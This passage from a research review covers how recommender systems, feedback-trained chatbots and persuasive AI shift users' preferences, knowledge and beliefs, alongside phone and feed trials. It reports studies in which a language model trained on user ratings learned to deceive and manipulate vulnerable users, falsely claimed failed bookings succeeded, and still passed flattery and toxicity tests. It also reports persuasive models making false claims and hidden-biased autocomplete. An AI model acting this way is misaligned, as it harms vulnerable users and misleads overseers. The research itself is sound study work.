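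Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. This adds to their concern, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one worked about as well. But the result also suggests that a firm might lose very little by ruling out manipulative strategies. The simulation had five users and three sources, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say it tells us little about how tampering would look on a real platform.

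A firm that wanted to rule them out would need a way to detect them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes, then comparing this with a "safe" change, such as the one that would happen if users saw items at random. At each step, the measure adds the chosen item's value to the user as she now is, minus its value to her as she would have been under the safe change. In the example above, if content B would still have been worth only 0.1 to her, each of the nine later steps adds 0.5, for a total of 4.5. A firm that subtracted more than a ninth of this total from B's score would prefer A again.

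In their simulations, a recommender trained for the long term drove users' tastes towards a single point. A short-term one did the same, but less strongly, so shortening a recommender's time horizon is only a partial fix. A recommender trained with the penalty avoided the manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. The penalty would also count against the piano course, which Carroll and colleagues accept for the sake of caution. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative change in preferences happens in practice, and experiments on real feeds can only partly fill that gap.

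### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers can train on users' reactions too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (The lead author is Marcus Williams, not the James Williams who campaigned against the attention economy.) They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

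The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. Some users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. Others asked political questions or wanted to book a ticket. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the therapy users' harmful plans and leaving out the drawbacks when people asked for advice. It agreed with political views however extreme they were. When the booking software failed, it often claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

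It is not very surprising that the model learned to give these answers, since the simulated users had rewarded them, but it learned quickly and despite its safety training. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly.

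Giving harmful answers only to vulnerable users can earn more approval than giving everyone honest ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that they approve of harmful answers 90% of the time and honest ones 30% of the time. Everyone else approves of harmful answers 10% of the time and honest ones 80% of the time. Average approval would be 79% if everyone received honest answers and less than 12% if everyone received harmful ones. If only the vulnerable users received harmful answers, it would be 80.2%, which a developer tracking the average would see as a slight improvement over honest answers for everyone.

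The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than they had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model helped more, but sometimes left behind subtler manipulation. Vulnerable users were easy for the model to identify because the researchers had written hints into their backgrounds, implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real users give less obvious clues, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has many more of them.

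Later evidence from real users is consistent with part of this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. Researchers studying real conversations have also found that users tend to approve of conversations with more potential to disempower them. Neither shows that a chatbot on the market has learned to single out vulnerable people.

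### Cheap answers and shared knowledge

People can also stop learning because the answers they get are good. Peterson's model, the earlier of two that describe this process, introduced the term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people (*Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the loop that causes it. Language models produce answers near the centre of their training data, so people who rely on them mostly meet those central ideas. These people then write similar things, developers train new models on their writing, and the range of ideas narrows again. In Peterson's model, learners choose between traditional methods and cheaper AI-assisted ones, so they can slow the narrowing if they think unusual sources are worth the extra cost. More varied AI answers would presumably slow it too.

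*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a more pessimistic result, in which better AI can make matters worse. Its model assumes that AI gives everyone accurate advice fitted to their own circumstances. A good decision takes both general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. When she works through a hard case, the same effort helps her patient and teaches her something other doctors could use. She gains almost nothing from helping other doctors, so she considers only her own case when deciding how hard to work. The AI tells her about the patient but, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general medical knowledge.

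The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. X is the precision of the community's estimate of some shared fact about the world. Y is the precision of one person's estimate of her own situation:

Y = s + a·e + τ

Here s is what she knows without trying, e is her effort, a is how much she learns from each unit of effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Leaving out a constant, her expected payoff is

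k·G(X) + c·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

G(X) is the probability that the estimate of the shared fact is close enough to be useful, and G(Y) is the same probability for her own situation. (With normally distributed errors, G(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) The last term is the cost of effort, with α greater than 1. The weights k and c add up to 1, c is positive, and there is no reward for understanding one's own situation alone, since a list of symptoms is useless to someone who knows no medicine. She works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

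c·a·G(X)·G′(Y) = e^(α−1)

More general knowledge raises the left-hand side, so people make more effort. More accurate AI raises Y, and extra precision helps less as Y grows, so people make less effort.

At the end of each period, the N members of a community pool what they have learned. Then the world changes a little, and a new cohort inherits

X(next) = 1 / [d + 1/(X + b·N·e)]

where b is the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields and d is how much the world has changed. Suppose that d is 1 and the stock of knowledge is 0.5. If people's efforts add another 0.5, the total is 1, and after the world changes it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5 again. This is a steady state. If AI halves what people add, the stock falls to about 0.43. The next cohort then has less general knowledge to apply to its own problems and so less reason to learn.

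### When the decline is permanent

In this model, the decline can become a trap only if the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), is above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the return to it falls by 1%. When the stock of knowledge, X, is very small, the effort required to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves people's effort but cuts the effort required to a quarter, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts people's effort to an eighth, which is less than the quarter required, so knowledge keeps falling.

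Below that threshold, the model has a stable steady state with some knowledge and an unstable one at zero. More accurate AI lowers the stable level, almost to zero if the AI is extremely accurate. But if people then stop using AI, knowledge rises again from any level above zero. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms for agency, such a society has low H but high Q.

With an elasticity above 4, zero knowledge is also a stable state, and there may be a tipping point between it and a high steady state. A community that starts above the tipping point settles at the high level, while one that starts below it eventually loses all its knowledge. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high level falls until, at a critical accuracy, they meet and disappear. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge falls to zero from any starting point, so a small improvement in AI can cause a very large loss.

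Recovery may be possible even past this point. Acemoglu and colleagues propose withdrawing AI advice until knowledge has built up again, then allowing it with a permanent cap on its accuracy. This works only if the stock of knowledge is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI. Below that, people would not learn enough to recover even under a complete ban. Anyone arguing that the decline would be permanent needs a mechanism of this sort, in which the prospects of recovery worsen as the decline continues.

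The equations also show how much the result depends on its assumptions. Several have to hold together before knowledge can fall to zero and stay there:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The elasticity of effort is above 4 | Knowledge recovers once people stop relying on AI |
| The world keeps changing, so knowledge goes out of date | The stock of knowledge never shrinks |
| Knowing one's own situation is useless without general knowledge | People always have some reason to learn, so knowledge cannot stay at zero |
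| AI produces no general knowledge | Knowledge settles above zero |
| Everybody responds to incentives in the same way | People who study for its own sake keep knowledge above zero |

An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption. At exactly 4, a 10% fall in the return to learning would cut people's effort by about a third. Somebody reading about investments in the evenings might respond that strongly, but medical students have to pass their exams whatever AI can do, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that such professional standards make effort less elastic. The threshold is also higher if the first few hours of study produce most of what is useful to others. For instance, it rises to 8 if general knowledge grows only with the square root of effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the result depends on an elasticity that the paper does not measure.

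It also questions the assumption that AI will continue to produce no general knowledge, which looks weaker as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that does produce it, with examples such as game-playing and theorem-proving, where software can check its own answers. If AI adds even a little general knowledge each period, the lowest steady state is above zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model all have the same preferences and live in cohorts that never overlap. In the equations, people who teach and study regardless of the payoff would have the same effect as AI that makes discoveries, because they add a fixed amount of knowledge each period. Neither objection removes the danger entirely, since a community could still be stuck at a level only slightly above zero.

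The assumption that knowledge goes out of date is the main limit on what we can learn from the model about independent thought. It fits finance and medicine, where last decade's understanding can be a poor guide, much better than it fits arithmetic or the ability to spot a bad argument. The people in the model also never become worse at thinking. Each new cohort weighs evidence perfectly and would go back to studying as soon as the benefits outweighed the effort. They lose shared knowledge and the motive to produce more. That would be a serious loss, but it could happen to people whose capacity for independent thought was intact. Showing that the capacity itself could disappear would require a model in which unused skills decay and are hard to relearn.

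*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises simulations by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox. In the paradox, easy copying spreads through a population without making it better off, because copiers depend on others to find out when the world has changed. Adding an AI system that learns from the population's average does not remove the paradox. People escape it if, after copying an answer that fails, they can override the AI and learn for themselves. Collins and colleagues also examine how relying on AI could erode people's ability to learn. This matters because escaping the paradox requires people who can still recognise a bad answer and work out a better one.

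The recovery plan also has practical problems. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* considers deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with a few exceptions. The cap would also be hard to set. For a very large community, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the critical level at which collapse occurs. With an elasticity above 4, α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the critical level. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this keeps society away from the tipping point, but a regulator who could not measure either quantity very well would have little room for error. They also judge policies by average welfare over the very long run, which gives no weight to the people living through the ban. Those people would have to vote for a policy that made their own decisions worse for the benefit of later cohorts.

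Sharing knowledge better is an easier remedy to defend. In the model, it always raises long-run welfare and lets AI become more accurate before a community's knowledge collapses. AI could do some of the sharing, but *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that a system which updates too quickly as it pools people's beliefs cannot reliably improve their learning across a broad range of conditions. Systems trained on local or specialised data can, and replacing several of them with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic.

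## Experiments that take away or alter phones and feeds

Models don't establish how feeds affect real people. Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't either, because being lonely or distractible may lead people to spend longer on their phones. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gives up an app, loses mobile internet or sees a different feed. Their trials provide good evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to, but much less evidence that feeds change what people believe or how well they think.

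### Using an app more than one wants to

Many people say they spend too long on their phones. Because this is easy to say, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) examined what people would do about it. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for around three months, early in the coronavirus pandemic.

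They define digital addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. A habit forms when using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A person has a self-control problem when she uses the app more than she would have chosen in advance. Someone can have a habit without a self-control problem, as a keen pianist does, so the experiment needed a separate test for each.

To test for habits, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a fall of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day over the first three weeks and 12 fewer over the next three. Since the group was no longer paid to cut back, the most likely explanation is that the apps had become less tempting.

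To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits, which users mostly could not override on the spot. People who always spend as long on an app as they intend to have no reason to set such limits. Yet 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

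Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes because resisting an app today also weakens the habit tomorrow. As a rough illustration, if each minute saved in one period saves another 0.54 minutes in the next, the total saving levels off at 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48 minutes.

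The 31% figure is much less certain than the 22 minutes. It depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade, although most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave larger figures. The participants had also volunteered and set limits that matched their own ideal screen time, with step-by-step help from the surveys, so a timer that people have to find in their phone's settings would probably reduce use less.

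These people resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since they took some trouble to restrain themselves. Their agency was weaker than they would have liked, but their judgement about their own habits looks intact. The control group underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day, and people correctly predicted that the payments would keep reducing their use after the payments ended. But they barely prepared for the payments, cutting down beforehand by only 12% as much as fully forward-looking people would have.

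A March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, according to a Brookings (2026) brief on the same experiment. The experiment supports the claim that people overuse these apps, at least under an economist's definition of addiction, which is broader than a doctor's. It cannot show which design features cause the overuse or what the designers intended.

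A timer doesn't help someone who stays on a platform because her friends are there. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this problem by offering American college students money to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, the students wanted around $50 to leave while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave. The $50 alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether the platforms made them better off. Staying was sensible for each student given what the others did, so the problem is coordination rather than weak will. This is a small example of people staying in an arrangement they dislike because none of them can safely leave first. However, the offer covered only four weeks, and some students may have wanted a break from the app rather than a permanent end to it.

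### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In the best-known early trial of quitting a platform, published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month before the 2018 American midterm elections. Researchers have since run similar trials in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the United States and France, each around an election or another politically charged event.

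| Trial | Time off | Well-being | Knowledge of the news | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | About a month | Rose | Fell | Fell between parties |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | One week | Rose | Fell | Rose between ethnic groups |
| United States, 2020 | Six weeks | Rose slightly | No significant change overall | No change |
| France, 2022 | About three weeks | Rose slightly | Fell slightly | No change |

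*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2020 trial more than ten times the size of any earlier one, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The longer absence had precisely estimated effects close to zero on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. It reduced political participation, mainly because people participated less online. Meta researchers worked on the study, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

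The French trial was smaller and used more typical methods. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,246 voters and offered a random half of them €80 to deactivate Facebook during the presidential election. Pooling their results with those of earlier trials, they estimate that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers political knowledge by 0.09. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd for well-being and about the 46th for knowledge.

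People who leave Facebook seem to lose some information without their judgement improving much. They probably lose it because Facebook shows news to people who would not look for it. If feeds damaged judgement in a way that wore off quickly, leaving should have made people better at telling true stories from false ones. The French researchers tested this with twelve headlines, half of them invented. People who had left Facebook became slightly worse at recognising true political stories and no better or worse at rejecting false ones. In the American trial of 2020, secondary analyses also suggested that people who left knew less about general news, though they may have become less likely to believe false claims.

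Recent work by Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) is consistent with these results. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* followed two panels of Americans and tracked many of their devices. People scored around 0.75 at telling true claims from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram made no meaningful difference to their scores. The study was observational rather than a trial, and time spent is a crude measure, since an hour of conspiracy videos counts the same as an hour of cookery.

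People who leave a feed do not necessarily use the time better. Many of those who quit in 2018 consumed more entertainment instead. Arceneaux and colleagues therefore sent half of their quitters four messages with advice, such as checking claims against other sources. By the first follow-up survey, they knew more about political news than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. Neither free time nor messages with advice seem to make people much more willing to look things up.

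All these trials share some weaknesses. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, and only about one in 530 ended up in the final sample. People who would not leave for $150 are missing, and they may be the ones the feed affects most. Compliance can also be poor. Only about 38% of the French users who received no advice said, midway through, that they had not looked at their Facebook feed at all. Trials of individuals also cannot show what would happen if a whole country left, because a person who quits alone still hears from others about what they saw online and watches television news that reacts to what is popular there.

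### Blocking the internet on phones

The capacities that James Williams worries about are closer to attention than to polarisation. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, with an average age of 32, and asked them to install an app that blocked all mobile internet for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. Half started at once, and the rest served as a comparison group for two weeks before starting.

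The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute computer task. Participants see pictures of cities and mountains one after another and press the space bar only for cities. Nine in ten pictures are cities, so pressing soon becomes automatic, and participants whose minds wander press for a mountain by mistake. The score measures how well they distinguish cities from mountains.

In the group that started first, the average score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 during the block. Two weeks later it was 2.85, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The waiting group's average went from 2.85 to 2.81 while it still had mobile internet, then rose to 3.00 during its own block. Across both groups, the improvement was 0.23 standard deviations of the change in people's scores, compared with 0.45 for well-being and 0.56 for mental health.

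Castelo and colleagues compare the gain in attention to reversing ten years of age-related decline. This makes a small effect sound large, because scores on this task decline slowly with age. Only about 59% of participants scored better after the block than before it. The group that started first also began with a lower score than the waiting group, so some of its improvement may have been drift back towards the average. The waiting group's later improvement is harder to explain that way.

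Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the block, and 119 (about a quarter of the total) kept it running for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main estimates rightly include everyone who stayed in the study, whether or not they complied, but only just over half of the recruits completed all three attention tests with valid scores. Those who finished the study had started with better mental health and attention than those who dropped out. At the outset, 83% of participants also said they were motivated to use their phones less. They knew what the trial was about, and no comparison group received a fake treatment, so people who expected to feel better may have said that they did. The attention task is less open to this problem than a questionnaire, though people who expect to concentrate better may try harder.

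The researchers also could not say why attention improved. During the block, people spent more time socialising, exercising and being outdoors, slept a little longer and felt more in control of themselves. These changes helped to explain the gains in mood but not the gain in attention. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, said in the McCombs School of Business article *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that the data suggest people are not adapted to constant connection. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a trial that lasted two weeks and mostly involved people who wanted to cut down.

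Ward is also known for the claim that a phone weakens thinking even when its owner isn't using it. In a 2017 paper, *Brain Drain*, he and his colleagues gave people tests of working memory and reasoning while their phones were on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. People did worse when the phone was close by. According to *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, some later studies confirmed that a phone's presence impairs performance, others found no effect or gave inconsistent results, and one suggested that a phone can help in some contexts. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, that found a small but real effect.

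Even if that is right, *Brain Drain* describes a distraction that ends when the phone is in another room. A phone beside the keyboard could make an office worker think slightly less clearly all day, and that would matter, but she would not have lost the ability to concentrate.

### Changing what a feed shows

Taking away a whole platform removes news, friends' photographs and abuse all at once. Other researchers have left people on the platform and changed the order or mix of posts, which gives better evidence of the ranking's effects.

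*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with the tweets they would have seen in date order. The ranking showed them more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked, which is direct evidence that what people click on differs from what they would choose on reflection. The study recorded reactions to particular tweets, not whether people's opinions changed afterwards. Ranking tweets instead by what users said they wanted reduced the anger but may have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

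During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested whether changing people's feeds alters their opinions. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the resulting papers. One experiment put users' feeds into date order for three months. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, so the usual ranking holds attention, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not detectably change. Another experiment found that reshared content spread political news but had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

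*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a third experiment, on echo chambers, in which researchers cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed, including extremity and belief in false claims. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or participation, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on Facebook advertising* (2025). Most of the presidential advertisements had been aimed at the candidate's own supporters anyway.

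A later trial on X did change how people felt. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Showing people fewer of them warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled their feelings by a similar amount. Neither change significantly affected engagement, as measured by reposts and likes.

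Several differences could explain why this trial found an effect and the Facebook trials did not. One is that it changed the posts most likely to cause hostility, while the echo-chamber experiment reduced posts of every kind from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs. Political content is a small part of what people see on Facebook. If one in twenty posts from these sources were political, removing a third of their posts would remove fewer than two political posts for every hundred they made.

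A second reason is that broad changes can have effects that cancel out. Showing Facebook posts in date order reduced incivility but increased content from untrustworthy sources. Deactivation removes both hostile arguments and friendly contact between groups. Losing that friendly contact may be why leaving Facebook made Bosnians more hostile to other ethnic groups. People who stayed on during a week commemorating the war may have seen members of other groups expressing regret.

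Timing may matter too. The Facebook trials surveyed people at the height of a presidential election, when most had made up their minds and television was also covering the campaign heavily. These explanations are hard to separate because the trials differ in platform, year and treatment. A good next step would be to repeat the X experiment on Facebook for several months, outside an election.

The X trial is better evidence of influence over feelings than of damage to independent thought, because a voter can come to dislike the other party through careful reasoning, or be tolerant without ever having thought about politics. It still bears on autonomy because the users in Milli's study said they did not want the posts that had this kind of effect on them.

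### Looking for a lasting loss

Nearly everyone in these trials was an adult who had used smartphones or social media for years, and the researchers changed that use for only a few weeks. Any permanent damage from the earlier years would be present in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Suppose, for example, that years of phone use had lowered an average person's score on the attention task from 3.2 to 2.8, and that two weeks without mobile internet raised it by 0.15. A trial would measure that benefit but could not detect the remaining loss of 0.25, because it would have no participants who had never had a phone. The same problem limits what we can conclude from the reassuring results. If six weeks off Facebook leaves polarisation unchanged, Facebook may never have affected it, or ten years of use may have affected it in a way that six weeks cannot undo.

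If Castelo and colleagues are right that blocking mobile internet improves attention within two weeks, then at least some of the harm phones had done to people's attention was temporary. This result is more naturally read as evidence against permanent loss, although people who worry about permanent loss sometimes cite it in support.

Habits are slower to change. In the blocking trial, the first group's daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161, then rose to 265 two weeks after the block ended. In *Digital Addiction*, the effect of the payments shrank from 56 minutes a day to 12 within six weeks. Smaller cuts may last longer. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which one group gave up smartphones for a week and another used them for an hour less each day. Four months later, the improvements in well-being were larger and steadier among those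 who had cut down, though participants reported their own phone use, which people estimate poorly.

To find a lasting loss of capacity, researchers would have to compare people who had given up their phones for a long time with similar people who had grown up without them. They would also need better tests, because pressing a key when a city appears is a reasonable measure of concentration but reveals little about whether someone can follow an argument, notice that it fails and change her mind.

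Children are the most important participants for testing whether the effects are permanent, because an adult who regains her concentration may be recovering a skill she learned before she owned a phone. Researchers are unlikely to be allowed to choose at random which children get smartphones for ten years. School phone bans are a partial substitute, but they cover only part of the day and are seldom assigned to schools at random.

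## Experiments on how far AI can change people's minds

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can argue with one person for as long as she will listen, answering each objection, while doing the same with a million others. *Persuasion Tools*, a blog post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), opens with a warning from the writer Wei Dai that software may one day find the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. People could then no longer join a discussion without "risking their object-level values being hijacked".

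Kokotajlo worries mainly that followers of ideologies could use AI persuasion tools to win converts and to strengthen their own faith against rival views. If this worked well enough, nobody could argue a society out of a mistake, and humanity would lose its ability to correct its course. He thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely. He expects the tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, leaving people somewhat worse at working out the truth together.

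Persuasion could fix beliefs in this way only if it worked on nearly everybody, lasted for years and withstood counter-arguments. Most experiments have tested only a single conversation or writing task.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most participants then talked to one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In an average condition, they moved people about nine points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.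 GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

Model size and personal information about the user made little difference to persuasion here, although people commonly fear that larger models will be far more persuasive and that models will exploit what they know about each person. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Giving the model personal information, such as the user's age, politics and reasons for her view, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

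Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. The researchers also built a scoring model from 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the scoring model chose the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with few resources could build very persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but this system would not have fitted on a laptop, because its scoring model was a version of GPT-4o.

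The most effective of eight strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was given no strategy. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than no strategy.

The models became less accurate as they made more factual claims. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's opinions by nearly 16 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive. A model asked for more and more facts may run out of good ones.

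### Competing with debaters and canvassers

A nine-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how far a skilled human could move people. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted June 2026 and since revised) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants typed messages to a persuader without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. The table shows how many points their agreement changed, relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

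| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

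The AI's advantage seems to come from speed, not from finding a hidden weakness in the human mind. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words, more than five times as many, almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The set-up also slowed the humans down, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The people in the study were also strangers to each other, whereas people often hear political arguments from friends and relatives.

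The team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to them raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p. Giving away part of a small windfall is an easy decision, so this result is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade people to give up their savings.

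### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People in those experiments knew that somebody was arguing with them, but software that completes sentences can influence people less openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them wrote with an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side.

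People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to defend it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant biased against social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect. People wrote 63% of their sentences with no help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

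Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. When its suggestions opposed a participant's own view, 30% said they were unbalanced, compared with 10% when the suggestions matched it. About a fifth of the participants whose views were opposed thought the assistant had influenced their argument. The posts also favored the assistant's position from the first sentence, which suggests that its arguments did not gradually win people over. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they have just written.

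*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Again, most participants were unaware of the influence. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced it.

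These effects are small, and the researchers chose an unusually strong bias. But this kind of influence fits the definition of manipulation better than an open argument does, because people cannot weigh an influence they haven't noticed. A person who leaves the task with a new opinion about the death penalty probably believes she reached it herself.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

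AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The control group talked to it about something else, and everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

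On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. Participants in the first study showed no detectable rebound two months later. Belief fell by about six points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

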